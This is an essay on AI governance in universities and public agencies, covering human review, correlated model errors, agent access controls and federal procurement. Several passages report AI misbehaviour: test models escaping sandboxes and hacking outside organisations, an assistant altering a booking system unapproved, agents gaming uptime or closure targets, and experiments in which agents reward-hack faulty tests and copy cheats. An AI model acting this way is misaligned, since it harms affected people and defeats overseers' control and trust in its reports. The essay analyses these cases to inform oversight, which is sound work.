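*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on AI in policing, calls human review of general-purpose AI "incoherent". It argues that a tool that does someone's analysis can save time only if that person doesn't redo the analysis, but proper review takes up the time the tool was supposed to save. This conflict is real, but partial review is possible. If a tool analyses complaints, for example, staff can read a random sample of them.

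Careful reading does catch errors. In *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of the UK public sector, one participant described a social worker who used Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary described "something completely different". If she hadn't read it, the person being assessed might have received the wrong care plan. The story is second-hand, and it doesn't show how many similar summaries went unread.

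### Measuring whether people check

Published rules require people to review AI output, but they rarely require anyone to check whether the review works. Lander University's provisional policy requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions and forbids staff to treat AI output as the deciding basis for them. The Department of the Interior and Michigan State also require review. None of these rules includes a way to check whether a reviewer examined the output or just approved it.

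The simplest way to measure whether people check an AI tool's outputs is to use records the software may already keep, such as how long people spend on each output and how often they change it. A lecturer who confirms 60 proposed grades in two minutes is not checking them properly. But a low rate of changes is ambiguous, because it could mean that the tool's outputs are good.

A better measurement would copy the teaching-video study. A department could mix summaries with known omissions into a batch of sound ones, ask staff to review them all, and count how many omissions they found. It should also count how often they rejected a sound summary, since someone who rejected every summary would catch all the faulty ones but be useless as a reviewer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on designing tests of how people work with AI, makes the same point and adds that people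 must be able to tell which decisions are theirs to make.

This test would take perhaps a day to prepare and an hour of each person's time. Getting staff to accept it would be harder, because they might see planted errors as a trap. The department would need to tell them in advance that it runs such tests, use invented complaints, and report only group results. The results would help it decide how much to rely on human review. If staff caught fewer than half of the omissions, as the experts did with the planted scores, the department should probably add another safeguard for summaries that affect people.

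### The same mistakes in many places

If two universities use the same model to read complaints, it may overlook the same kinds of complaint at both. Before AI, different people read the complaints at each university, so even if both handled them badly, their mistakes would probably have differed. With a shared model, neither university would have reason to suspect a problem, and comparing results might even reassure them.

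Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. Using several suppliers should reduce it, but perhaps by less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In one set of 71 models, they did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

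Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain why adding more models may not solve the problem. They studied AI traders, and looked at the part of each decision that the gap between an asset's price and its true value did not explain. If that part has variance σ² for each of N models, and the average correlation between models is ρ, the variance of their average is:

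(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As the number of models N grows, (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero, but ρσ² stays the same. In their data, the variance was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 even with an unlimited number of models, so using many models would remove only about half of it.

In the same study, more capable models were more strongly correlated, and it made no significant difference whether they came from the same company. That differs from what Kim and colleagues found, but they studied hundreds of models, while Ross and colleagues studied only seven. Buying from a second company most likely helps a little. Neither study covered tasks like summarising complaints, so the size of the effect in a student services office is unknown.

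Agreement between models can be helpful as well as harmful. When the simulated traders had accurate information, having more of them kept prices closer to the true value. But prices strayed five to seven times further from the true value than in a market without AI traders when all the traders read the same misleading commentary.

Some researchers doubt that monoculture is a serious problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) are not convinced that it makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere, such as by every employer they apply to. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the amount of "excess" agreement between models depends on the baseline. Because some questions are hard and some wrong answers are tempting, models would often agree even if they had nothing else in common. Random guessing, the baseline that Kim and colleagues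 used, therefore makes the agreement look more surprising than it is.

Kim and colleagues' simulation of hiring had mixed results. Twenty simulated firms each ranked the same applicants using a randomly chosen language model, then interviewed their top quarter. About 20% of applicants, some of them presumably unsuitable, got no interview anywhere, whereas almost everyone would have got one if the firms had ranked people at random. In a fuller simulation, in which firms made offers and applicants chose between them, applicants who found jobs got ones they preferred when every firm used the same model.

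One clear advantage of a shared model is that the supplier can repair it for everyone at once. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, and no university had to do anything. But somebody has to notice the fault first. Flattery on that scale was obvious to the public, but a slight tendency to leave out complaints about the reader's office might never be noticed.

Published rules normally cover one institution's tools, so they don't require monitoring for errors that several institutions share. Hiring law has the same gap. Kim and colleagues point out that New York City requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but that there has been little research on what happens when many firms use the same one.

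Measuring shared errors would take cooperation more than money. Ten universities could each summarise the same fifty invented complaints with their own approved tool and record which complaints the summary left out. If two tools each left out 10% at random, they would both omit the same complaint only 1% of the time. A much higher figure would suggest that the tools share a blind spot or that some of the complaints were trivial, and the universities would need summaries written by people to tell which. Invented complaints contain no personal data, so the security office would have little reason to object. But EDUCAUSE's shared index of vendor questionnaires closed because the forms went out of date, and somebody would need to maintain a shared set of test results too.

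### Depending on a few suppliers

Institutions that share a supplier can also lose it at the same time. In June 2026, Anthropic released its Fable model on a Tuesday, and by Friday the US government had suspended foreign nationals' access to it on national security grounds, which forced Anthropic to take it offline. Access has since returned. McIntosh writes that on that Friday most universities could not have said which courses relied on the model, what they would use instead, or how long switching would take. He cites no survey, but the claim is plausible because approved lists usually record which data a tool may receive, not which work depends on it.

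Universities and agencies may be using only a few AI suppliers. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini dominate AI use in the public sector, according to *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey covering several countries. Microsoft has built much of Copilot on OpenAI's models, so the three products may not run on independent models. In California, both public university systems and the state agencies now have deals with OpenAI, so a faulty update could reach all of them in the same week.

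An institution could measure its dependence with a register that lists, for each important service or course, the product, the model behind it, the alternative and the time needed to switch. The IT office already has most of the product names, but it would have to ask suppliers for the models and departments for the rest. The register would still be incomplete because, according to the same survey, public employees have mostly taken up these tools on their own rather than through their employers.

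## Can AI agents be managed like staff with accounts?

Someone who reads an AI summary still decides what to do next, even if the summary is misleading, whereas an AI agent decides and acts itself. A university could have an agent reply to the two hundred student complaints, update the records and pass serious cases to another office. Someone then has to decide what the agent may access and change, and who is responsible for its mistakes.

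Security offices already have a method for managing AI agents, because they have long managed people with legitimate access to their systems. A new employee in student services gets an account in their own name, which opens the complaints database but not the payroll. The system records what the account does, a manager answers for the work, and IT closes the account when the employee leaves. These controls limit the damage anyone with an account can do, so the office doesn't need to know who is dishonest. They also cover careless employees and thieves using stolen passwords, which security staff count as insider threats too.

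### The official guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, applies much the same method to agents. CISA (2026), one of the six agencies, announced the guidance on 1 May. It advises organisations to treat AI security as part of ordinary cyber security, since AI runs on the same software, hardware and networks as other IT systems.

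| Control | For an employee | For an agent, under the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A named account | Its own cryptographic key and an entry in a register; the system refuses any agent that isn't on it |
| Minimum permissions | Access to the files the job needs | The narrowest access the task allows, with short-lived credentials for sensitive actions |
| Logs | A record of logins and changes | A record of decisions, tools used and messages to other agents, which the agents can't edit |
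| Owner | A line manager | A person or office that carries the risk and answers for errors |
| Off switch | IT closes the account | Operators can interrupt a task, reverse its effects or go back to an earlier version |

The agencies also want the system to check an agent's permissions at every request. In their hypothetical example, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The log looks normal because it records these as the actions of a trusted agent.

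A person should approve actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. The complaints agent might draft replies on its own but need approval to send them.

A university that followed the guidance closely wouldn't build the complaints agent yet. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and complaints that include students' names are sensitive.

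Technical standards are less advanced. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project on how existing standards for accounts could apply to agents. It is a draft by staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, and consists largely of questions. One is how to set minimum permissions for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. Another concerns agents that combine information. For example, an agent allowed to read both anonymous complaints and room bookings might reveal who complained by matching the two. The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November conference talk by its co-author Galluzzo (2026).

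### Separate accounts and borrowed ones

Universities disagree about whether an agent should have its own account. Stanford University's *Responsible Agentic AI* asks people to use a separate service account where feasible, to give the agent only the access it needs, and to confirm any action that reaches outside the university. It warns that agents often inherit their user's permissions and can send mass emails or edit records in bulk, so one mistake can affect many people.

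At the University of Vermont, an agent normally uses the user's account. The university's *Agentic AI Guidance* tells users to review the agent's work before, during and after the task, and not to let it do anything they couldn't do themselves. This is simple and keeps a person responsible. But if the agent sends a student the wrong reply, the log may show only that the reply came from the staff member's account. An investigator would struggle to tell whether the employee was careless or the agent was faulty, which is one reason the six agencies want each agent to have its own identity.

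The University of Missouri System's *Responsible Use of AI Tools* treats using an AI tool that acts for an employee as equivalent to letting another person use that employee's access, which the university's acceptable-use policy forbids. The existing rule against sharing accounts therefore covers agents, at least until the university approves them.

Universities tend to hold people responsible for an AI agent, whichever account it uses. Wharton's *Agentic AI Guidelines*, which cover systems at the University of Pennsylvania, assume that users are responsible for whatever an agent does on their behalf. That works for one assistant with one user, but responsibility is less clear when an agent in student services passes a case to one in the finance office, and the second agent refuses a refund because of the first one's error.

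### How many organisations check agents as they act

Delinea, which sells identity security, surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees for a report this autumn. They worked in eight countries, for organisations with at least 500 staff that were using or testing AI. According to Campus Technology's *Survey Reveals Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools* (2026), 99.7% of the leaders said they had a formal policy on what data AI tools and agents may access. Only about 51% said their organisation checked that access against the policy in real time, and 19% said it could detect in real time when an agent reached data outside its intended scope.

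Controls for ending agents' access are also incomplete. Of the leaders, 58% said they had some way to end AI access automatically when a session finished, though not necessarily for every agent, and 42% said that many agents' credentials stay active until an audit. Leaving a former employee's account open until the next audit would be an obvious security failure.

Delinea profits if organisations worry about this, and its most alarming figure is vague: 87% of the leaders had experienced *or suspected* an incident in which AI reached sensitive information that its task didn't require. The near-universal policies are also hard to reconcile with the EDUCAUSE survey, in which even some security professionals in higher education knew of no AI policy. Universities are probably behind Delinea's respondents. The gap between having a policy and enforcing it is still believable, because the leaders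 were describing a weakness in their own organisations.

### Harm without an outside attacker

Security reviews usually look mainly for outsiders and careless users, so they can miss harm that an agent causes by itself. Comparing agents with staff corrects this weakness, because employers limit what even trusted staff can do, and the same limits work on agents.

The six agencies include alignment problems in their security guidance. Alongside stolen credentials and prompt injection, they list agents that find loopholes, misread what people want, give false information or hide what they have done. In their example, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible switches off security updates because updates require a restart. Alignment researchers would recognise this as a problem in their own field. The agencies recommend testing for loophole-seeking during development and monitoring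 for differences between what an agent reports and what it does.

GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a small case from August in which an AI assistant got its user into gym classes outside the permitted booking period by changing the booking system without the user's approval. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. Australia's cyber security centre cited the case as an example of the misaligned goals described in its guidance. Ordinary controls would probably have helped, such as preventing one customer's account from changing another's place, whether a person or an assistant was using it.

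The most serious cases of 2026 happened at the companies that build the models. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The company called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three incidents in which a model had reached the internet. On 30 July it announced that its models had hacked three outside organisations (PBS News, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*).

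Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic noticed the incidents at the time. OpenAI learned of the breach about a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's incidents had gone undetected since earlier in the year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company* (2026). Anthropic's records allowed it to find the incidents later but did not prevent them. A university with a small security team is unlikely to read its agents' logs sooner than these companies did.

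These cases show that a barrier around an agent can fail even when specialists build it. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion in a statement that TechCentral.ie quotes, saying it needed to strengthen its model's alignment as well as its protections and monitoring. The cases don't show that an office assistant is likely to break into another organisation, since Anthropic's models were taking cybersecurity tests, which is very different work from answering complaints.

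The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the inquiry in mid-October. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the Commission is now preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. Publicly, the Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

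The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' models were still in testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Act does not apply, universities and agencies may have to rely on developers to disclose such incidents voluntarily.

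### Agents that copy one another

When an employer catches an employee cheating and rejects the work, it expects this to deter colleagues from cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026), at Harvard Business School, tested whether AI agents are deterred in the same way. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, and wrote down the design and predictions before each experiment. About 16,000 of the agents used the same model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

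Each agent received a programming problem with a test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program would fail it. Agents were told not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if, for example, it made its program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

In most of the team experiments, agents could also open a file containing their teammates' earlier code. An automatic check usually marked code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest work. Vaid then changed what the file showed.

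| What agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because they worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and rejected in nearly every case | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
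| A cheat with no label, with the same warning | 20% |

All of these figures are for gpt-5.6-luna, but they come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated, about five times the rate for agents working alone.

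Vaid suggests two reasons. An "accepted" label seems to work as permission, and agents often mentioned it in their written reasoning. The file also contains a method for passing a test that no honest program can pass, and labeling it "rejected" doesn't remove it. Some agents cheated without an example. In teams whose file was still empty, a third cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted.

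The agents' behavior depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. But Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the brand isn't a reliable guide for buyers.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the same networks moved on to a new problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

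The experiments all used programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Agents in a student services office may behave the same way, but that is a guess. If several agents shared a case history and one closed complaints by sending empty acknowledgements, the others could see that this worked. Permission checks would not stop them from copying it, because each agent needs to read the history and close cases to do its job.

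People also copy rule-breaking, and Vaid based the predictions on research about people. But an office worker who cuts corners rarely leaves colleagues a complete set of instructions, and the colleagues don't all have identical training. A security office that relies on the comparison with staff should therefore pay more attention to what agents can read. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see, and getting warnings to the team before marking it. Removing rejected cheats from the shared file might also work, but nobody has tested it in this setting.

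Unlike a member of staff, an agent can be restarted, which may remove most of a bad habit it picked up at work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems within the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39%. Restarting won't remove tendencies from training, so a university that replaces a misbehaving agent with another on the same model will get the same tendencies.

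### Agents that work faster than reviewers

A manager can usually supervise an employee because both work at about the same speed. An agent might draft two hundred replies to students in a few minutes. A person who took two minutes to check each one would need nearly seven hours, and "approval fatigue" would probably set in long before the end. The six agencies accept that agents can outpace human monitoring, and that agents' logs may be too long and repetitive for anyone to find the important parts.

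Software can do some of the checking. The agencies suggest limiting how quickly an agent may act, pausing it automatically when its behaviour looks unusual, and having another agent compare new tasks with policy. In a July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended live monitoring and a way to halt agents. Vaid's reviewer is some evidence that AI can check other AI systems, but it was looking for a kind of cheating that is easy to define, and an unfair reply to a student is harder to recognise.

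It makes sense to focus human review on actions that are hard to undo. An agent can reclassify a complaint without waiting for review, because someone can change it back, but it can't recall a sent email. A university could hold the agent's outgoing replies for a day and have someone read a sample before they are sent.

### The wrong goal with the right permissions

Permissions can control whether an agent may close complaints, but they can't determine whether closing a particular complaint was right. An agent that closed difficult complaints early to keep its closure numbers high would have a valid identity, use only its own permissions and leave a complete log. The agencies propose comparing an agent's current objective with the approved one, which would catch an agent that had taken on a new task. This agent's objective would still be "resolve complaints", so the comparison would miss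 the problem.

Security offices don't judge the quality of an employee's work. When student services hires someone, IT gives that person an account, and the head of student services decides whether they treat students fairly. The comparison with staff therefore supports giving agents two supervisors, one for access and another for the quality of their work. If a university copies only the security arrangements, it will know what its agent did, but nobody will be responsible for judging whether the agent did it well.

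The developer also controls some of the agent's behaviour. Microsoft has published a draft code under which its own models would accept shutdown, avoid expanding their goals, and fail at a task rather than work around a rule, according to Campus Technology's *New Microsoft AI Code of Conduct Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft expects a revised version to guide its models from 2027. A university's off switch is more dependable if the model doesn't resist shutdown, but the university can't train the model to accept it.

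### How much of the alignment problem this covers

Managing agents like staff works best against an agent that goes beyond its task, and separate logs help expose false reports about its work. Gaming a target is harder to catch because every step may be permitted. The approach does almost nothing to prevent sycophancy, because an agent needs no special access to write a summary that flatters its reader.

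The method therefore limits the damage a misaligned agent can do, but does little to show that the agent is misaligned. It is still valuable because it works even when nobody knows how the agent will behave, and universities can use it with software and skills they already have. But all five controls need someone to maintain them.

Limits on an agent's permissions protect students less as the agent becomes more useful. An agent that can only draft replies is fairly safe, because a person reads them and decides what to send. Letting it send replies and close cases saves a university more time, but each new permission removes a limit that protected students from its mistakes.

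## Can a purchasing contract set how a model behaves?

The best evidence that a purchasing contract can affect how a model behaves comes from the US federal government. Since 2025, agencies have written terms on model behaviour into their contracts. Suppliers have to promise that a model is truthful and politically neutral, and agencies have to be able to test it. In 2026 the Pentagon also tried to make one supplier drop its own limits on what the military could do with its model.

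*Procurement as Policy* (2019), by the Berkeley scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, argues that an agency that buys a machine-learning system also buys its designers' choices about goals, acceptable errors and how much officials may decide for themselves. If the agency treats this as an ordinary purchase, the supplier makes those choices without public participation or a record of the reasons. Mulligan and Bamberger wanted agencies to treat such purchases as policymaking and to think through the choices openly.

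### Testing on the agency's own data

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set out its rules for buying AI in memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). The rules apply to competitions that agencies open from 30 September 2025 and to older contracts when agencies renew them.

M-25-22 requires contracts that let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter, but it doesn't prescribe how a model should answer. The agency must use its own test data, which should resemble the data the system will handle. The supplier should not have access to the test data, so that it can't tune the model to pass. An agency may let the supplier run the tests, but must then supervise closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce.

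An agency could use these terms to find the slanted complaint summary by comparing the tool's summaries for the criticised office with those for outsiders. Anyone with an account can run that test, but a contract can also require the supplier to act on the result. M-25-22 encourages agencies to require suppliers to correct behaviour the agency has defined as unacceptable, and to restore the previous version if a new one falls below standard. The requirement to restore the previous version would have suited the GPT-4o update.

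These stronger terms are only encouraged, and each agency has to decide what counts as failure. M-25-22 also does not cover national security systems, the intelligence agencies, or common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text. An AI feature that a supplier adds to ordinary office software may therefore be exempt from rules that apply to a stand-alone chatbot.

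### Truthful and neutral by order

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) directs agencies to buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer requests for facts or analysis truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars it from manipulating its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

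Truth-seeking is close to what alignment researchers call honesty, and a summary that dropped most of the criticism in a file would arguably breach it. The neutrality principle forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements, so it doesn't obviously cover a slant that training produced by accident. It also allows such judgements if the user asked for them or can readily see them. Suppliers can meet the second condition by disclosing the model's standing instructions, specifications or test results.

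People disagree about whether the order is itself neutral. Some of its examples of distortion are easy to accept, such as an image model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers. But it also lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts that distort AI, and a social scientist who studies either might consider an answer biased if it avoided them.

In December 2025, OMB issued instructions for carrying out the order in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The table compares this memorandum with M-25-22.

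| | M-25-22 on buying AI | The neutrality order and M-26-04 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour required | Whatever the agency defines as fit for purpose | Truthful answers and no hidden partisan judgements |
| Evidence the supplier must give | Access and time for the agency's tests, or reproducible results of its own | Its usage policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; a channel for feedback |
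| Evidence the agency may ask for | Regular monitoring by the supplier; notice of new features | Bias tests and their methods; honesty and accuracy scores; standing instructions; content filters |
| If the model fails | The contract may require a correction or a return to the old version | Time to correct the fault, then termination, with the supplier paying to remove the system |
| Position in late 2026 | No expiry date | Expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it |

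M-26-04 requires federal agencies to request system cards, which university reviewers seldom seem to use, and to obtain enough information to judge whether a model complies. But the evidence that would best show whether a model is truthful or neutral is optional and comes from the supplier. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies could address the first criticism by testing for bias on their own data, under contract terms that M-25-22 already requires.

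Agencies that buy through a reseller may get less information, because the reseller has only what the developer agrees to share. M-26-04 covers more ordinary software than M-25-22, since it also requires agencies to ask about language models built into other products.

M-26-04 also requires agencies to give users a way to report outputs that violate the principles. This should catch answers that annoy users, but few people will report a summary that flatters them.

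### A clause for every AI contract

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from, so one clause there can reach much of the government. On 6 March 2026 it published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), for all its contracts for AI capabilities. According to *AI for Government* (2026), a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the clause would have set requirements on where the AI came from, how suppliers used data and managed changes, and how well the system performed. It would also have overridden suppliers' commercial terms on AI, which include their usage policies, so a clause like this could remove limits on use from civilian contracts too.

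GSA published the draft as part of a routine update to its contracts, outside the usual process for making regulations, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). Contractors initially had two weeks to comment. GSA then postponed the clause and extended the deadline to 3 April, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

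GSA issued a revised version of its proposed clause on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes the obligations it would place on contractors that process government data with language models. GSA had changed the title from safeguarding AI systems to safeguarding data within them, which suggests a move back towards what purchasing offices know best. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) reports that the revision also includes requirements on ethical AI development. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

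### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's Claude models had passed the Pentagon's security checks long before the company's dispute with the department. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and FedRAMP had authorised Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

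Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about how the military could use Anthropic's AI. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term that allowed "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the department to include a similar term in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

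Anthropic's argument was partly about what its model could do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

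The Pentagon argued that the government should decide how to use its tools within the law. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic had offered exceptions only if officials called to request them in real time, which a commander could hardly rely on during an operation. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but argues that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

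Anthropic refused the new term on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label the company a "supply chain risk", and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. Congress wrote the law behind that label to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems, but the Pentagon used it to settle a dispute about what a model may do. The formal decision of 3 March rested on a joint recommendation from the Pentagon's acquisition chief and its CIO, and the CIO then told the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

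Anthropic sued in two courts, under different statutes, and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and neither side disputed that Anthropic couldn't access the model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government's remaining argument was that officials could not trust a company that had criticised them in the press. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it due process. She permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, MeriTalk reports.

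On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of Anthropic from military contracts (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. One of the three judges dissented.

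On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court takes the case, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

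### Policy made by contract

A government can use contracts to influence how AI models behave without passing a new law. It can refuse to buy a model that doesn't meet its terms, while everyone else remains free to buy it. The neutrality order makes this argument, saying the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market but is obliged not to buy untruthful ones.

Contracting rules can also change faster than most statutes on a new technology pass. Agencies had to add the neutrality terms to their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026, less than eight months after the president signed the order.

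Purchasing rules can also be more detailed than a statute. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article, calls the memoranda "intermediate instruments" that convert broad principles into practical structures and procedures. For example, a rule can turn "trustworthy AI", a principle almost any supplier will endorse, into a quarterly test that a supplier can fail, using data it has never seen.

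The main objection is that few people take part. OMB issued M-25-22 and M-26-04 without giving the public a formal say. GSA's first clause was open to comment for four weeks, including the extension, and a member of the public would have had to notice it in an update to sales contracts. The delay and revision that followed show that outsiders can still have an effect, but the best-informed ones were contractors and their lawyers, who mostly care about the cost and risk to suppliers. Mulligan and Bamberger worried that suppliers would set policy because officials weren't paying attention. Here officials are paying close attention, but they still decide with little of the public reasoning that the two scholars wanted.

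Enforcement is also weak, because an agency has to notice a breach, prove it and be willing to lose a tool that its staff use every day. An agency can also go too far. The Pentagon ended its dispute by excluding the supplier altogether, and Lin found that the government had acted mainly to punish criticism.

Finally, the values can change with the administration. M-25-22 replaced a Biden administration memorandum on the same subject, and M-26-04 will lapse after two years unless OMB renews it. A future administration could keep the same procurement process but define bias quite differently. Some of the underlying principles have lasted, though, as M-25-22 still relies on principles for trustworthy AI from an order that Trump signed in December 2020.

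Suppliers sell much the same models to everyone, so these changes could reach customers who have no say in them. If a developer retrained its main model to satisfy federal buyers, it would also change the answers a student gets in Canada. It may be cheaper to leave the model alone and adjust its standing instructions for each customer, an option M-26-04 mentions. Values set this way would be easier to change, and students elsewhere would be less affected.

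### What a buyer can demand

Large federal buyers can get changes to the product itself. Anthropic built a separate line of models, Claude Gov, for national security customers, and wrote a more permissive usage policy for the Pentagon. When the commercial Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, Anthropic worked with the agency to make the model usable for its mission. So the government shapes how models behave, often through informal requests that never appear in a contract.

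But even the Pentagon couldn't make Anthropic accept its terms, though OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of their break. A buyer's power depends on its budget and on whether other suppliers will agree to its terms.

Universities have much less to offer suppliers than federal agencies do. The known terms of Cal State's contract, OpenAI's largest with a university, cover price, data and ownership. A college that wants a few hundred accounts will usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms or go without. But at renewal, a university could ask for notice before a new model arrives, permission to run and share its own tests, and a right to leave if the tool fails them. These terms are in M-25-22 and would be a small burden for a supplier. A supplier that already grants them to federal agencies would struggle to argue that they are impossible.

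Smaller public bodies can also share contract wording. The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José started in 2023, has hundreds of member agencies, mostly state and local. It publishes free templates, including a vendor agreement and an AI FactSheet, a form on which the supplier describes the system's training data, performance, known biases and the conditions in which it works badly. A small town can use them without hiring a lawyer who knows about AI, and a supplier that gets the same questions from many cities has a reason to prepare good answers.

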